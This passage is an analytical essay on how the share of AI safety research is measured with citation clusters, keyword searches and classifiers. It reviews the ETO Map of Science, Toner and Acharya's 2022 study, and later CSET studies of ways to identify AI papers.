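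A language model then names the clusters. Until April 2026, users had only an ID number and a list of keywords to identify each cluster, according to *New update to the Map of Science*. ETO now gives Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview each cluster's main fields, its keywords and the titles of its 10 core papers, which have especially strong connections to the rest of the cluster. The model writes a title and a summary, and another prompt checks the result and rewords the summary to be neutral and short. ETO checks some clusters by hand for invented content but warns that errors may remain.

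Even an accurate cluster title can omit a minority topic. If a cluster has 600 papers on reinforcement learning and 60 on reward hacking, the 10 core papers may all be about reinforcement learning. Someone searching for safety research by title would then miss the reward hacking papers.

### What the age rules mean for a young field

ETO forms its clusters using only papers that are at least 1,000 days old at the time of clustering. Its pages give different dates for the last full clustering (summer, fall or December 2025), so the cutoff falls somewhere between September 2022 and March 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so almost none of the research on the safety of chatbots and their successors influenced the cluster boundaries.

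This affects AI safety more than most fields. More than half of the 608 documents that Azmi and colleagues found with the phrases "AI safety" and "safe AI" came from 2024 and 2025, which made them too recent to be included.

The newer papers are still on the map, but ETO had to fit them into clusters formed from older papers. The first papers on a new topic cite older work, so they join that work's cluster. Later papers cite the first ones and tend to join the same cluster. A new topic may therefore stay together inside a cluster about something else, or it may be scattered if its first papers joined different clusters.

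ETO creates clusters only at full updates, so a new topic can't get its own cluster between them, however fast it grows. Even at a full update, a topic needs enough papers that are old enough to qualify. A paper from December 2024, for example, won't qualify until September 2027.

The rule makes sense because new papers have had little time to attract citations, and ETO found that papers with few connections made the results less stable. But it also makes the map least reliable for fields where most of the work is new. Growth figures can also be misleading, because a cluster that seems to be growing quickly may contain a new topic that has little to do with the papers that formed it.

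### From citations to citations and text

ETO built the clusters from citations alone until December 15, 2025, when it added text similarity. In *Big changes to the Map of Science*, ETO explained that some of the old clusters contained articles on very different themes only because one cited another. It expects the new clusters to be more coherent, but the announcement gives no measurements of the improvement.

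Text links should help with papers that have few citation links, such as many recent preprints. They may also cause new mistakes, because the same word can mean different things. For example, "alignment" is also a common term in genetics, where it means matching up DNA sequences. Embeddings account for surrounding words, so they should separate these meanings better than a keyword search, but probably not perfectly.

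The new method redrew the clusters completely, though their number changed little. CSET (2023) reported over 85,000 clusters in the map as of December 2023. The new method produced nearly 92,000, and ETO now lists about 91,000. ETO warns that the new clusters do not correspond one-to-one with the old ones and that users should treat them as separate entities. The eight safety clusters that Toner and Acharya identified in 2022 therefore have no direct successors, and comparing their sizes with those of current clusters would not show how much the field has grown.

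Until recently, outsiders could see the clusters only through the Map of Science, because the dataset included data ETO had licensed from commercial providers. On July 16, 2026, ETO published a new version of the dataset on Zenodo, a public repository for research data. The new version includes each cluster's title, summary, number of articles, keywords, leading authors and top papers. It also includes about 116,000 patent clusters.

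Outside researchers can now search all the clusters for topics such as interpretability or reward hacking, and check a cluster's top papers to see whether its title fits. The fields that ETO lists for the release do not include each cluster's share of safety articles, but the ETO map can filter by that share, using a tag that ETO gives to articles about AI safety. By default, the filter shows clusters in which at least 10 percent of the articles from the past five years have the tag. A cluster with 1,000 recent articles, 90 of them about safety, would not appear unless the user lowered the threshold. Anyone looking for where alignment papers now fall should therefore try several thresholds, since papers scattered among large clusters are the most likely to stay hidden.

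### Eight groupings of the same astronomy papers

A clustering that barely changes from run to run may still change a lot with a different method. In 2017, several research teams tested this by sorting the same 111,616 papers into topics, each in its own way. The papers appeared in 59 astronomy and astrophysics journals between 2003 and 2010. *Comparison of topic extraction approaches and their results* (Velden, Boyack and colleagues, 2017) compared eight of the groupings.

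| Information used | Algorithm | Papers covered | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct citation | Smart local moving, an improved Louvain | 91% | 22 |
| Direct citation | Infomap | 91% | 22 |
| Direct citation | Memetic search, which lets topics overlap | 91% | 111 |
| Bibliographic coupling | Louvain | 97% | 13 |
| Bibliographic coupling and text | Louvain | 98% | 11 |
| Words and other details of each record | Louvain | 100% | 32 |
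| Words and other details of each record | k-means | 100% | 31 |
| Direct citation across all of science | Smart local moving | 96% | 555 |

The number of topics ranges from 11 to 555, and much of this variation comes from the settings rather than from disagreement about the structure of astronomy. The two matching totals of 22 are not evidence of agreement, because one was selected to match the other. The team that used smart local moving had produced groupings of 22, 42, 115 and 434 clusters, and Velden and colleagues chose the one with 22 to match the Infomap result.

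The four groupings from that team are not neatly nested either. *Citation-based clustering of publications using CitNetExplorer and VOSviewer* notes that a cluster in the most detailed grouping may overlap with more than one cluster in the next most detailed. Raising the resolution can therefore redraw boundaries as well as divide existing clusters. The paper recommends making several groupings and choosing the one that suits the purpose. This is sensible advice for exploring a field, but it leaves a lot of freedom to someone measuring a field's size, since each grouping could give a different total.

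The share of papers covered also depends on the method. The teams that used only direct citations within the astronomy set left out about 9,800 papers because no chain of citations connected them to the main body of the network. The groupings based on words kept every paper. ETO avoids large losses by using text links and reattaching leftover papers, though a paper with only weak links could still end up in an unsuitable cluster.

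The grouping with 555 topics is the closest to CSET's approach because it started with clusters covering all of science and then identified where the astronomy papers were. A field that looks compact when clustered alone can be spread over hundreds of clusters in a clustering of all science, especially when some of its papers have more in common with work in neighboring fields.

Two participants, Shenghui Wang and Rob Koopman, tried both Louvain and k-means on the same word-based data. After comparing their results with the other teams' results, they suggested that how a team represented the papers mattered more than which algorithm it used. If this is true in general, ETO's addition of text to its citation data was a bigger change than replacing Leiden with another algorithm would have been.

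Velden and colleagues thought that astronomy could be divided up in several equally valid ways, so they deliberately did not name one grouping as correct. The comparison therefore could not establish which grouping was best.

### Which topics form clusters

Medical research allows a different kind of test, because the US National Library of Medicine labels papers with subject terms from a fixed list. Bascur, Verberne and colleagues used these terms in *Which topics are best represented by science maps?* to see which topics a clustering keeps together. They used 2,941,119 papers published between 2013 and 2017 from the medical database PubMed, and 10,191 subject terms in 14 categories, such as diseases, organisms and geography.

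One study examined maps that other researchers had made with the Leiden algorithm, some from citations and some from the wording of titles and abstracts. Each type came at three resolutions, with roughly 300, 2,500 and 21,000 clusters. For each subject term, the study selected the clusters with the most papers on that topic until they covered a quarter, half or three-quarters of all the topic's papers. It then calculated the purity (precision) of the selected clusters and examined how few were needed.

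Suppose a topic has 1,000 papers, and the four clusters with the most papers on it contain 500 of them, along with 1,500 papers on other subjects. Covering half of the topic then takes four clusters, and their combined purity is 25 percent. Using these clusters to count papers on the topic would give 2,000, twice the true number, and would still miss half of the relevant papers.

Bascur and colleagues ranked the 14 categories by purity under 45 combinations of resolution, coverage and topic size. Diseases came first in all 45 on the citation maps and in 43 on the text maps. Geography was almost always last. Both types of map had the same five best categories and the same four worst, which were geography, information science, health care, and disciplines and occupations. A follow-up, *Use of diverse data sources to control which topics emerge* (2024), explains that someone looking for research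 about a particular country will therefore find few clusters about it, or none.

Information science, the category that includes computing, came second to last in 27 of the 45 combinations on the citation maps, so AI safety may also be hard to find on such a map. However, the papers in this test were mostly biomedical. A paper that uses machine learning to detect lung cancer will probably cite other work on lung cancer, and may join a cluster about the disease. Papers in computer science journals wouldn't be grouped by disease, so computing topics might do better on a map of that literature.

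AI safety papers can similarly end up grouped by the techniques they use. Whether they form a safety cluster instead depends on whether they cite and resemble each other more than they cite and resemble other papers that use the same technique.

The experiment gives some reason to think that adding text could help. Diseases and organisms usually formed purer clusters on the citation maps, while information science tended to do better on the text maps, though less consistently. Citations did better relative to text as clusters became smaller and as the selected clusters had to cover more of a topic. ETO's clusters are fairly small, and a count of safety papers needs to cover as much of the field as possible, so citations should remain valuable. But Bascur and colleagues tested citations and text separately, so their results cannot show how well a combination like ETO's would work.

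## Eight citation clusters found by Georgetown researchers in 2022

Most earlier descriptions of AI safety research had been conceptual. Toner and Acharya used CSET's citation clusters to see where researchers were doing safety work in practice. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists their brief among the important papers on classifying AI research.

### Choosing the areas and keywords

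Toner and Acharya left out legal, political and social research and searched for three kinds of technical work. They wrote a list of keywords for each kind, along with three general keywords: "AI alignment", "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence".

| Area | What it covers | Keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Keeping systems within safe limits in all conditions | "adversarial example", "adversarial learning", "error correction", "failsafe" (in three spellings), "graceful degradation", "machine learning security", "safe exploration", "safety margin" |
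| Interpretability | Understanding how systems work and how they may fail | "explainab\*", "interpretab\*", "transparency" (the asterisk allows any ending) |
| Reward learning | Having a system learn its reward function, especially from people, instead of specifying it directly | "corrigibility", "human feedback", "imitation learning", "inverse reinforcement learning", "reward learning", "scalable supervision", "specification gaming", "value learning", "wireheading" |

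The three areas came mainly from DeepMind's scheme and a list by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds AI safety research. Open Philanthropy's categories were reward learning, reliability and interpretability. It wrote the list to give fellowship applicants examples of promising topics, warned them that it was not a literature review, and expected researchers to find more categories.

Toner and Acharya drew on a third document, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), in which Everitt, Lea and Hutter found seven groups of problems that recurred in the research agendas of safety organizations. One was corrigibility, or whether a system will cooperate when people try to correct it. Toner and Acharya's search includes corrigibility only as a keyword under reward learning. Another group, the consequences of advanced AI for society, falls outside their definition. They say their three areas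 are not a complete breakdown of the field.

They also dropped terms that were too common to be useful. DeepMind describes distributional shift, adversarial inputs and unsafe exploration as sources of robustness problems. Toner and Acharya turned the last two into keywords but left out "distributional shift" because the phrase is used in many areas of machine learning, and this affected what they could find out about robustness.

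### From 42 clusters to eight

The search produced 42 clusters in which at least 5 percent of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were AI papers. Toner and Acharya set the keyword threshold low to catch clusters whose papers mostly use other words, and planned to remove irrelevant clusters by hand.

CSET's work in 2023 supports this approach. CSET searched titles and abstracts for 13 words related to trustworthy AI, such as "robustness", "safety" and "security". Only half of the papers in its main cluster on adversarial examples contained any of them, but Toner and Acharya had judged 96 percent of the papers in the most similar cluster on the older map to be relevant. The two searches used different words, but simply counting CSET's 13 words would evidently have missed a lot of research on adversarial examples.

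Next, Toner and Acharya read 20 to 30 titles from each of the 42 clusters: the 10 most cited papers, 10 core papers and up to 10 reviews, all from the previous five years. They rejected 29 clusters, which covered subjects such as visual navigation, electronic health records and spelling correction. The keyword "error correction" probably brought in spelling correction.

The researchers read the titles and abstracts of a random sample of papers from each of the 13 remaining clusters and estimated the share that was relevant. They chose sample sizes that gave a margin of error of 10 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, which takes about 96 papers in a large cluster where half the papers are relevant. They then dropped every cluster with an estimated share below 40 percent, which left eight.

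| Cluster | Main content | Papers | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robustness** | | | |
| 3735 | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| 48621 | Adversarial examples, data poisoning, backdoor attacks | 967 | 82% |
| 83739 | Testing and verifying machine learning systems | 781 | 79% |
| **Interpretability** | | | |
| 9891 | Making models, especially neural networks, easier to interpret | 3,521 | 86% |
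| 17893 | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| **Reward learning** | | | |
| 5424 | Robots that learn from and work with people | 2,252 | 68% |
| 24156 | Inverse reinforcement learning, human feedback, demonstrations | 1,352 | 81% |
| 78510 | People teaching robots and giving them feedback | 435 | 62% |
| **Total** | | **15,197** | |

The 40 percent cutoff hardly affected the result. The five rejected clusters had estimates between 12 and 28 percent, so any cutoff from 30 to 55 percent would have left the same eight. Together the rejected clusters contained about 530 relevant papers, far fewer than the clusters that Toner and Acharya kept.

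All five had been candidates for interpretability, and deciding what counted as interpretability was harder than applying the cutoff. One rejected cluster, on natural language processing, included research on how neural networks represent language, which helps people understand the networks, but also research on making them perform better. Toner and Acharya could not clearly separate the two and called their 16 percent estimate for this cluster especially tentative.

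### How many of the 15,197 papers are relevant

The total of 15,197 includes every paper in the eight clusters, whether or not it concerns safety. Multiplying each cluster's size by its estimated relevance and adding the results gives a better count of safety papers.

| Area | Papers in clusters | Relevant papers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6,154 | about 5,640 | 92% |
| Interpretability | 5,004 | about 4,200 | 84% |
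| Reward learning | 4,039 | about 2,900 | 72% |
| All three | 15,197 | about 12,700 | 84% |

The reward learning figures are less certain than they appear in the table, because the brief gives two estimates for each of two clusters. For cluster 24156, the main text gives 81 percent and the appendix gives 56 percent. For cluster 78510, the figures are 62 and 59 percent. Using the appendix's figures lowers the number of relevant reward learning papers to about 2,550 and the overall total to about 12,400.

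The 3-point gap is well within the margin of error, but the 25-point gap is not. Two people applying the same standard to separate samples, each with a margin of 10 points, should get results more than about 14 points apart only one time in 20. Toner and Acharya don't explain the discrepancy. It could be a typing error or a figure left over from an earlier draft. They could also have changed their minds about which papers counted, since they describe several difficult decisions about that.

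The stated margin covers only sampling error. It doesn't cover disagreement about what is relevant, which could easily be larger. Even so, using one set of figures instead of the other changes the overall total by less than 3 percent, and both clusters stay above the 40 percent cutoff with either set.

### What "less than 1 percent" measures

To estimate the share of AI research that is about safety, Toner and Acharya counted all the clusters in which more than half of the papers were about AI. These nearly 2,000 clusters contained over 1.9 million papers. Dividing 15,197 by 1.9 million gives 0.8 percent, and using only the relevant papers gives about 0.7 percent, so they estimated the share at less than 1 percent.

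Correcting for precision makes little difference. Recall is a much bigger problem, because nobody counted the safety papers in the other AI clusters. If one in 100 papers in those clusters concerned safety, that would add about 19,000 safety papers, more than the total number of papers in the eight clusters. The safety share would then be about 1.7 percent.

A cluster of 4,000 papers on deep reinforcement learning could contain 190 papers with the keywords and still fall below the search's 5 percent threshold. Toner and Acharya acknowledge this problem. I therefore read their figure as the share of AI papers in clusters devoted to three safety topics, which is probably lower than the share of AI papers about safety.

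The figure also combines papers from many years. The robustness clusters contained almost no papers from before 2014, while the AI total includes older research. If half of the AI papers were published before 2014 and nearly all of the safety papers came later, safety's share for the later period would be about 1.6 percent. The real split is unknown, but safety's share of new research was probably higher than its share across all years.

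CSET got a very different result from a broad keyword search of a similar collection. It searched AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for its 13 trustworthy AI words and found at least one in 322,209 papers, or 14 percent. CSET did not treat this count as a measure of trustworthy AI research, because the words also appear in papers on subjects such as using AI to check whether cyclists wear helmets.

### The cluster that held "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

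Toner and Acharya came across another cluster, number 54141, that contained discussions of AI safety itself. Its 1,268 papers and books covered subjects such as the risks of AI, superintelligence and the philosophy of intelligence, and included some technical safety research. Its most cited work by far was *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book predicting that machines would surpass human intelligence within decades. The second most cited, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, restated concerns about advanced AI as technical problems for machine learning researchers. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* followed.

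Toner and Acharya described this cluster in an appendix and left it out of the eight because fewer than half of its papers counted as AI papers. They estimated that 41 percent of its papers were relevant, just above their cutoff, so it might have qualified without the AI rule. Including it would raise the safety share only from 0.8 to just under 0.9 percent, but it would change the picture of the field considerably by adding one of the best-known papers on AI safety.

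The cluster may have failed the test because of how CSET identified AI papers. CSET's *Creating a Map of Science and Measuring the Role of AI* describes a classifier, trained on preprints in arXiv's AI and machine learning categories, that labeled English-language papers from 2010 onward. Kurzweil's and Moravec's books are too old to have been labeled, and more recent essays on the future of AI probably don't look much like machine learning preprints.

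A 50 percent threshold for AI share favors computer science. CSET's *Locating AI Research in the Map of Science* reports that 95 percent of clusters with an AI share of 50 to 75 percent belonged to computer science, as did 99 percent of those with a higher share. Only 59 percent of clusters with an AI share of 10 to 25 percent did. The threshold suits a search for technical work, but it tends to remove clusters in which computer scientists and philosophers or social scientists discuss the same problem.

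### Reward learning inside robotics

Toner and Acharya included reward learning because it might help with specification, one of DeepMind's three categories. But all three reward learning clusters they found belonged to research on how people and robots interact. Their explanation is that reward learning mostly uses reinforcement learning, which researchers had applied most often in robotics.

The researchers counted a paper as relevant if its goal was to have a system learn or infer a reward function. In inverse reinforcement learning, for example, a system observes behavior and works out what reward could have motivated that behavior. The researchers excluded studies of how people respond to different robots and of how to design a robot's facial expressions.

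Learning from demonstrations, in which a robot watches a task and tries to copy it, was a borderline case. A robot can copy a movement without understanding its purpose, and much of this research did not seem aimed at richer reward functions. Toner and Acharya included it anyway.

That decision matters because most of the work in cluster 5424, the largest of the three, concerned demonstrations. If more than half of its papers were about demonstrations and none of them counted, its relevance would fall from 68 percent to below 18 percent. The cluster would then miss the cutoff, and the total would drop from 15,197 papers to 12,945.

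Much of the research in these clusters was also done for other reasons, such as making robots respond better to individual users. Many of these papers would presumably have failed Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's check on motivation. Toner and Acharya concluded that reward learning fits the idea of AI safety less well than robustness or interpretability does.

The link with robotics also reflects when the map was made, which was before ChatGPT's release. Developers now routinely use human feedback to train language models, so a new search for the same keywords would probably find many more papers outside robotics.

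### Whether adversarial examples crowd out other problems

Robustness was the clearest of the three categories, and adversarial examples dominated it. These are inputs designed to make a system fail, such as a photo altered slightly so that a model mistakes a school bus for an ostrich. Cluster 3735, almost entirely about adversarial examples, held 72 percent of the papers in the robustness clusters. The other two robustness clusters also included some work on the topic.

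Toner and Acharya suggested that the perceived prestige of adversarial examples may have led researchers to neglect related problems. They offered this as a hypothesis for others to explore.

The Georgetown researchers' keyword list makes it hard to tell whether AI researchers paid more attention to adversarial examples than to distributional shift. Three of the eight robustness terms concern deliberate attacks or security: "adversarial example", "adversarial learning" and "machine learning security". After the Georgetown team removed "distributional shift", no term directly described a model that fails because conditions have changed since its training. "Safety margin", "graceful degradation" and "failsafe" are general engineering terms that a machine learning paper on this problem might never use. A large cluster on distributional shift would have made the list only if at least 5 percent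 of its papers contained one of the other keywords. The search would therefore have favored adversarial examples even if AI researchers had given both problems equal attention.

Better evidence comes from a search that used no adversarial terms. For *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021), Drenkow, Sani and colleagues looked for studies of how models cope with natural problems such as snow, poor lighting and camera sensor noise. They searched an engineering database for words beginning with "robust", together with terms for computer vision and deep learning, and found 53 suitable studies. Nearly half of the studies they excluded were only about adversarial robustness.

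This supports the view that adversarial examples received more attention than natural problems with images. The natural problems were also far from solved. In 11 of the studies that Drenkow and colleagues reviewed, noise reduced a model's accuracy by more than 20 percent even when the researchers had used a method meant to make the model robust.

However, Drenkow and colleagues distinguish rare conditions, such as a snowstorm, from true distributional shift, such as moving a system that reads street signs to another country. Their review therefore provides little evidence of how much research there was on the problem that Toner and Acharya left out. There was clearly some, since ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which used a later version of the map, lists detecting out-of-distribution inputs (those unlike a model's training data) among the themes of its notable safety clusters.

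An imbalance between topics would not prove that one had crowded out another either, because adversarial examples might have attracted people who would otherwise have worked on something unrelated to safety. Proving it would require tracking what individual researchers worked on, or what funders supported, before and after 2014, when the first of the two founding papers on adversarial examples appeared, and Toner and Acharya did not attempt this.

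The topic has continued to grow. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini kept a list of papers on adversarial examples that had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. That is about three times as many papers as in cluster 3735, though the list and the cluster use different inclusion rules.

### Countries and the search in Chinese

Research grew in all three areas during the second half of the 2010s, and the United States published the most in each. China came second in robustness, with rapid growth between 2018 and 2020. The European Union was a close second in interpretability, with China much further behind. The EU was also second in reward learning, but its output there had grown little in recent years, and China had risen to third.

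Toner and Acharya suggest that the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, may have encouraged European work on interpretability. Lawyers disagree about whether the 2016 law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but the possibility of such a right could have made the topic more attractive. The brief does not test this idea.

Each area consists of two or three clusters, so the rankings depend on which clusters passed the screening. The American lead is the best-supported finding, because ETO later found it too, using a different method. ETO estimated that 40 percent of AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022 had American authors, compared with 19 percent for Europe and 12 percent for China. That count omits articles without an English title or abstract.

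Toner and Acharya informally checked whether they had missed research in Chinese. CSET's corpus included China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a database of Chinese publications, so they translated their keywords and looked for more clusters where the translated terms were common, but found none. They concluded that Chinese researchers either published on these topics in English or cited enough English-language work to end up in the same clusters.

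Other explanations are possible. Chinese researchers may use terms that a direct translation would miss, or their papers may be spread too thinly across clusters to pass the threshold. Papers with no recorded citation links would not be in any cluster. In a later summary of the brief, Acharya asked whether researchers in China think about these areas, and about AI safety in general, in the same way as Western researchers. If they don't, translated keywords would be a poor way to find their work.

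### A map that changed before publication

Toner and Acharya described their study as an initial, exploratory look that relied on subjective judgments. One limitation was that CSET rebuilt the map in August 2021, after they had identified their clusters but before the brief came out in February 2022. The new map used more data and a more stable clustering method. The eight clusters no longer existed in their original form, so Toner and Acharya listed the most similar new cluster for each.

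CSET's 2023 search for trustworthy AI used the rebuilt map, so it partly tests whether the safety clusters survived the rebuild. CSET selected the 18 clusters in which at least 25 percent of the papers contained one of its 13 search terms. Four of these were also on Toner and Acharya's list of closest matches, including all three robustness clusters and the larger of the two interpretability clusters. Robustness and interpretability were therefore still recognizable on the new map, even though the search terms and threshold had changed.

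None of the matches for reward learning appeared, probably because none of the 13 words describes how a system learns what people want. The words included "privacy", "fairness" and "security", so the 18 clusters covered algorithmic fairness, methods for keeping training data private, and attacks on face recognition.

Toner and Acharya had rejected cluster 86537, which mixed a few interpretability papers with work on negotiation and English classes. They found no coherent theme in it and judged only 15 percent of it relevant. Its closest match on the rebuilt map was a cluster about explaining the behavior of reinforcement learning systems, and 34 percent of that cluster's papers contained one of CSET's words. Toner and Acharya might well have kept the cluster if they had used the rebuilt map.

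## Four ways of finding AI papers, compared

Toner and Acharya got their figure of less than 1 percent by dividing the number of papers in their safety clusters by 1.9 million AI papers. That total depends on how AI papers are identified, and AI research also lacks agreed boundaries. *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) tested how much the choice of method matters by using four methods to find AI research among about 72.6 million publications in CSET's corpus, all from 2010 or later and each with at least one citation link.

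### The four methods

The keyword search looked for 104 English and 35 Chinese terms in titles and abstracts, such as "machine learning", "random forest" and "image processing". CSET had chosen the terms by hand in 2019 and 2020.

The field-of-study method came from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database that Microsoft has since closed. It represents each field by an embedding of text from Wikipedia and the academic sources Wikipedia cites, then scores papers by how close their embeddings are to the field's. Schoeberl and colleagues counted a paper as AI if artificial intelligence or machine learning was among its three highest-scoring subfields. This rule uses only the ranking, so a paper with low scores in every subfield could still qualify.

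The third method was a classifier trained on arXiv's subject labels, which authors choose and volunteer editors check. Schoeberl and colleagues treated six labels as AI (artificial intelligence, language, computer vision, machine learning, multiagent systems and robotics) and trained the classifier to predict whether a paper would have any of them. The classifier works only on English text.

For the last method, Schoeberl and colleagues used Toner and Acharya's approach to totaling AI papers and counted every paper in a research cluster if most of the cluster's papers were classified as AI. They classified the English papers with an older version of the arXiv classifier and the Chinese papers with the keyword search, so this method was not independent of the others.

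### Similar totals, different papers

| Method | AI papers found | Share with a Chinese affiliation | Recall on conference papers | Precision on arXiv | Recall on arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 2.49 million | 44% | 50% | 79% | 62% |
| Fields of study | 2.72 million | 41% | 44% | 80% | 64% |
| arXiv classifier | 2.71 million | 38% | 81% | 89% | 87% |
| Research clusters | 1.73 million | 35% | 76% | 89% | 72% |

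The method that found the most AI papers found 57 percent more than the one that found the fewest. The results differed even more on individual papers. About 5 million papers counted as AI under at least one method, but only about 595,000, or 12 percent, counted under all four.

Fields of study and the arXiv classifier gave almost the same total, but only 56 percent of the papers found by either one were also found by the other, so each found about 1.2 million papers that the other missed. Two studies could therefore report the same number of AI papers but cover rather different sets of papers.

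*AI Definitions Affect Policymaking* (Murdick, Dunham and Melot, 2020) had a similar result in an earlier comparison of a keyword search, a method from the publisher Elsevier that weighted keywords using machine learning, and an early arXiv classifier. The methods found 1.08, 1.42 and 1.73 million papers, and all three agreed on 19 percent of the papers. Agreement rose to 32 percent among the most cited 1 percent.

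The choice also affects comparisons between countries. Murdick and colleagues found that China overtook the United States in highly cited AI papers in 2018, while the Allen Institute for AI had projected 2025. The two groups defined AI differently, but they also differed in how they assigned papers to countries and handled ties in citation counts.

Missing data add to the problem. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* could not assign a country to 39 percent of AI papers from 2024. China's share was 17.8 percent of all the papers, or about 29 percent of those with a known country.

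### How well the tests measure accuracy

Schoeberl and colleagues had no correct labels for the full corpus, so they tested the methods on two smaller collections. One had 88,305 papers from 13 leading AI conferences, all of which they treated as AI papers. The arXiv classifier found 81 percent of them, but its training data included many of the same papers, so that figure is probably too high.

The conference test also has an error in the other direction, because some of the papers aren't really about AI. The classifier "missed" a study of Silk Road, an anonymous online marketplace, from a World Wide Web conference, but leaving that out seems right. It also missed a paper about releasing data for data mining without exposing private information, which is closer to the privacy research that Juric and colleagues counted as AI safety. A search for safety research only among papers labeled as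 AI would miss that paper.

The other test used arXiv papers that the researchers had kept out of the training data. The classifier had the highest precision (89 percent) and recall (87 percent) of the four methods. But about 16 percent of the test papers were about AI, compared with perhaps 4 percent of the full corpus, and precision falls when the topic is rarer.

The test figures imply that the classifier wrongly labeled about 2 percent of the non-AI papers as AI. At that rate, it would mislabel about 1.2 million of the roughly 60 million non-AI papers in English in the full corpus, or over 40 percent of the 2.71 million papers it counted as AI. The real number is probably much lower, because most non-AI papers on arXiv are about physics, mathematics or other areas of computer science, which are easier to confuse with AI research than nursing is. Still, the tests support the claim that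 the classifier beats the other methods more strongly than they support its total.

### What the AI total does to the safety share

Suppose a researcher has found 34,700 safety papers and needs an AI total to divide by.

| Source of the AI total | AI papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Research clusters | 1.73 million | 2.0% |
| Keyword search | 2.49 million | 1.4% |
| arXiv classifier | 2.71 million | 1.3% |
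| Fields of study | 2.72 million | 1.3% |

Using the largest total instead of the smallest lowers the share from 2.0 to about 1.3 percent, with no change in the amount of safety research. Toner and Acharya might therefore have found a share even further below 1 percent with any of the other three methods.

In practice, the safety count may change too. ETO ran its safety classifier only on articles labeled as AI, so a broader definition of AI would put more papers through the classifier. If it added 986,000 papers to the smallest total and 1 percent of them concerned safety, the share would fall from 2.0 to about 1.6 percent. The share would stay at 2.0 percent only if safety papers were as common among the added papers as among the original ones. That seems unlikely if most of the added papers apply AI to subjects such as crops or medical scans.

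The gap can be wider when the corpus also changes. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* counted more than 600,000 AI publications in Scopus for 2024, while Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 using an automatic topic classifier on OpenAlex. If there were 6,000 safety papers that year, they would be 1.0 percent of the first total and 2.3 percent of the second.

The counts differ partly because Stanford HAI included only computer science papers, which make up 57 percent of the AI publications in the Scopus study. Applying that percentage to 2024 leaves about 340,000, still a third more than Stanford HAI found.

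### Why keyword lists go out of date

Researchers' vocabulary changes as their methods change, a problem known as vocabulary drift. Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020), in *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*, measured its effect on a list of 100 terms that CSET had written in early 2019. They tested the list on arXiv papers from 2010 to 2019 and scored it with F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

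F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

The list had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.43, for an F1 of 0.55. It did best on papers from 2019, with an F1 of 0.61, and steadily worse on older ones. CSET built the list by searching, reading the results and adjusting the terms, so the terms presumably fit the language of the time best.

Drift may not explain the whole decline. AI papers were rarer on arXiv in the early 2010s, which would lower precision even if the list made errors at the same rate. Dunham and colleagues found that the classifiers they tested also did worse on older papers, and attributed this largely to having fewer early examples for training.

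The same problem should affect papers written after the list was compiled. Neither the 2019 list nor the slightly longer one that Schoeberl and colleagues used contains "large language model", "transformer" or "diffusion model". An abstract about making a large language model refuse dangerous requests would match only if it also used an older term, such as "reinforcement learning".

This can create a false trend in the safety share. Suppose 100,000 AI papers are published in each of two years, including 2,000 about safety each year, and the safety count is correct. If an aging keyword list finds 60,000 of the AI papers in the first year and 40,000 in the second, the safety share appears to rise from 3.3 to 5 percent.

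Keeping a list current is difficult. Elsevier started with 800,000 candidate terms and cut them to 797, but the outside experts it consulted could not agree on a common set. Schoeberl and colleagues tried two ways of maintaining CSET's list with less effort, but the old terms did better in their tests.

A classifier trained on arXiv is easier to update because authors keep labeling new papers. The number of papers with AI labels grew by 130 percent between CSET's 2019 classifier and the one compared here. Precision rose from 83 to 89 percent and recall from 85 to 87 percent, though CSET also switched to a newer language model.

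### Language models as labelers

Language models can also find AI papers without a fixed word list. Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024), in *AI on AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 the titles and abstracts of arXiv papers and asked whether each was AI research. With the best instructions, GPT-4 matched the arXiv labels 94 percent of the time. That is only about 10 percentage points better than answering "not AI" every time, which would have matched about 84 percent of the labels if the sample had the usual arXiv mix. Toney-Wails and colleagues also suspected that GPT-4 might have memorized some of the labels.

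Labeling millions of papers this way would have been expensive, so they had GPT label about 76,000 papers from across the sciences and trained a smaller classifier on the results. The smaller classifier recognized 82 percent of a set of papers from the same 13 conferences, compared with 73 percent for a classifier trained on arXiv labels. The improvement was especially large for papers from SIGIR, an information retrieval conference, where the rate rose from 21 to 59 percent.

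But every paper in this test counted as AI, so a classifier that called everything AI would have scored 100 percent. When Toney-Wails and colleagues checked the new classifier against GPT's own labels, its precision was only 70 percent. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a looser standard for what counts as AI.

CSET later used language models to identify papers on narrower topics. In *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash summarize each paper in one sentence, then decide from the summary whether the paper was about developing large language models, designing and manufacturing chips, or neither.

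| Topic | Papers since 2010 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development of large language models | 58,764 | 88% | 100% |
| Chip design and manufacture | 1,198,381 | 86% | 73% |

The perfect recall should be treated with some caution, because fewer than one paper in 1,000 was about developing language models and Aiken and colleagues do not report how many of these papers their test sample contained. The method saved a lot of labor, since people labeled papers only when writing the prompts and doing the final check.

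Most of these methods judge a paper by its title and abstract. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) tested what this leaves out when looking for papers that use AI as a research method, a broader group than papers about AI itself. A language model searched for AI methods in the abstracts of 347,522 *PLOS ONE* articles and, separately, in their methods sections. It found AI in 2.1 percent of the articles from the abstracts and 7.6 percent from the methods sections.

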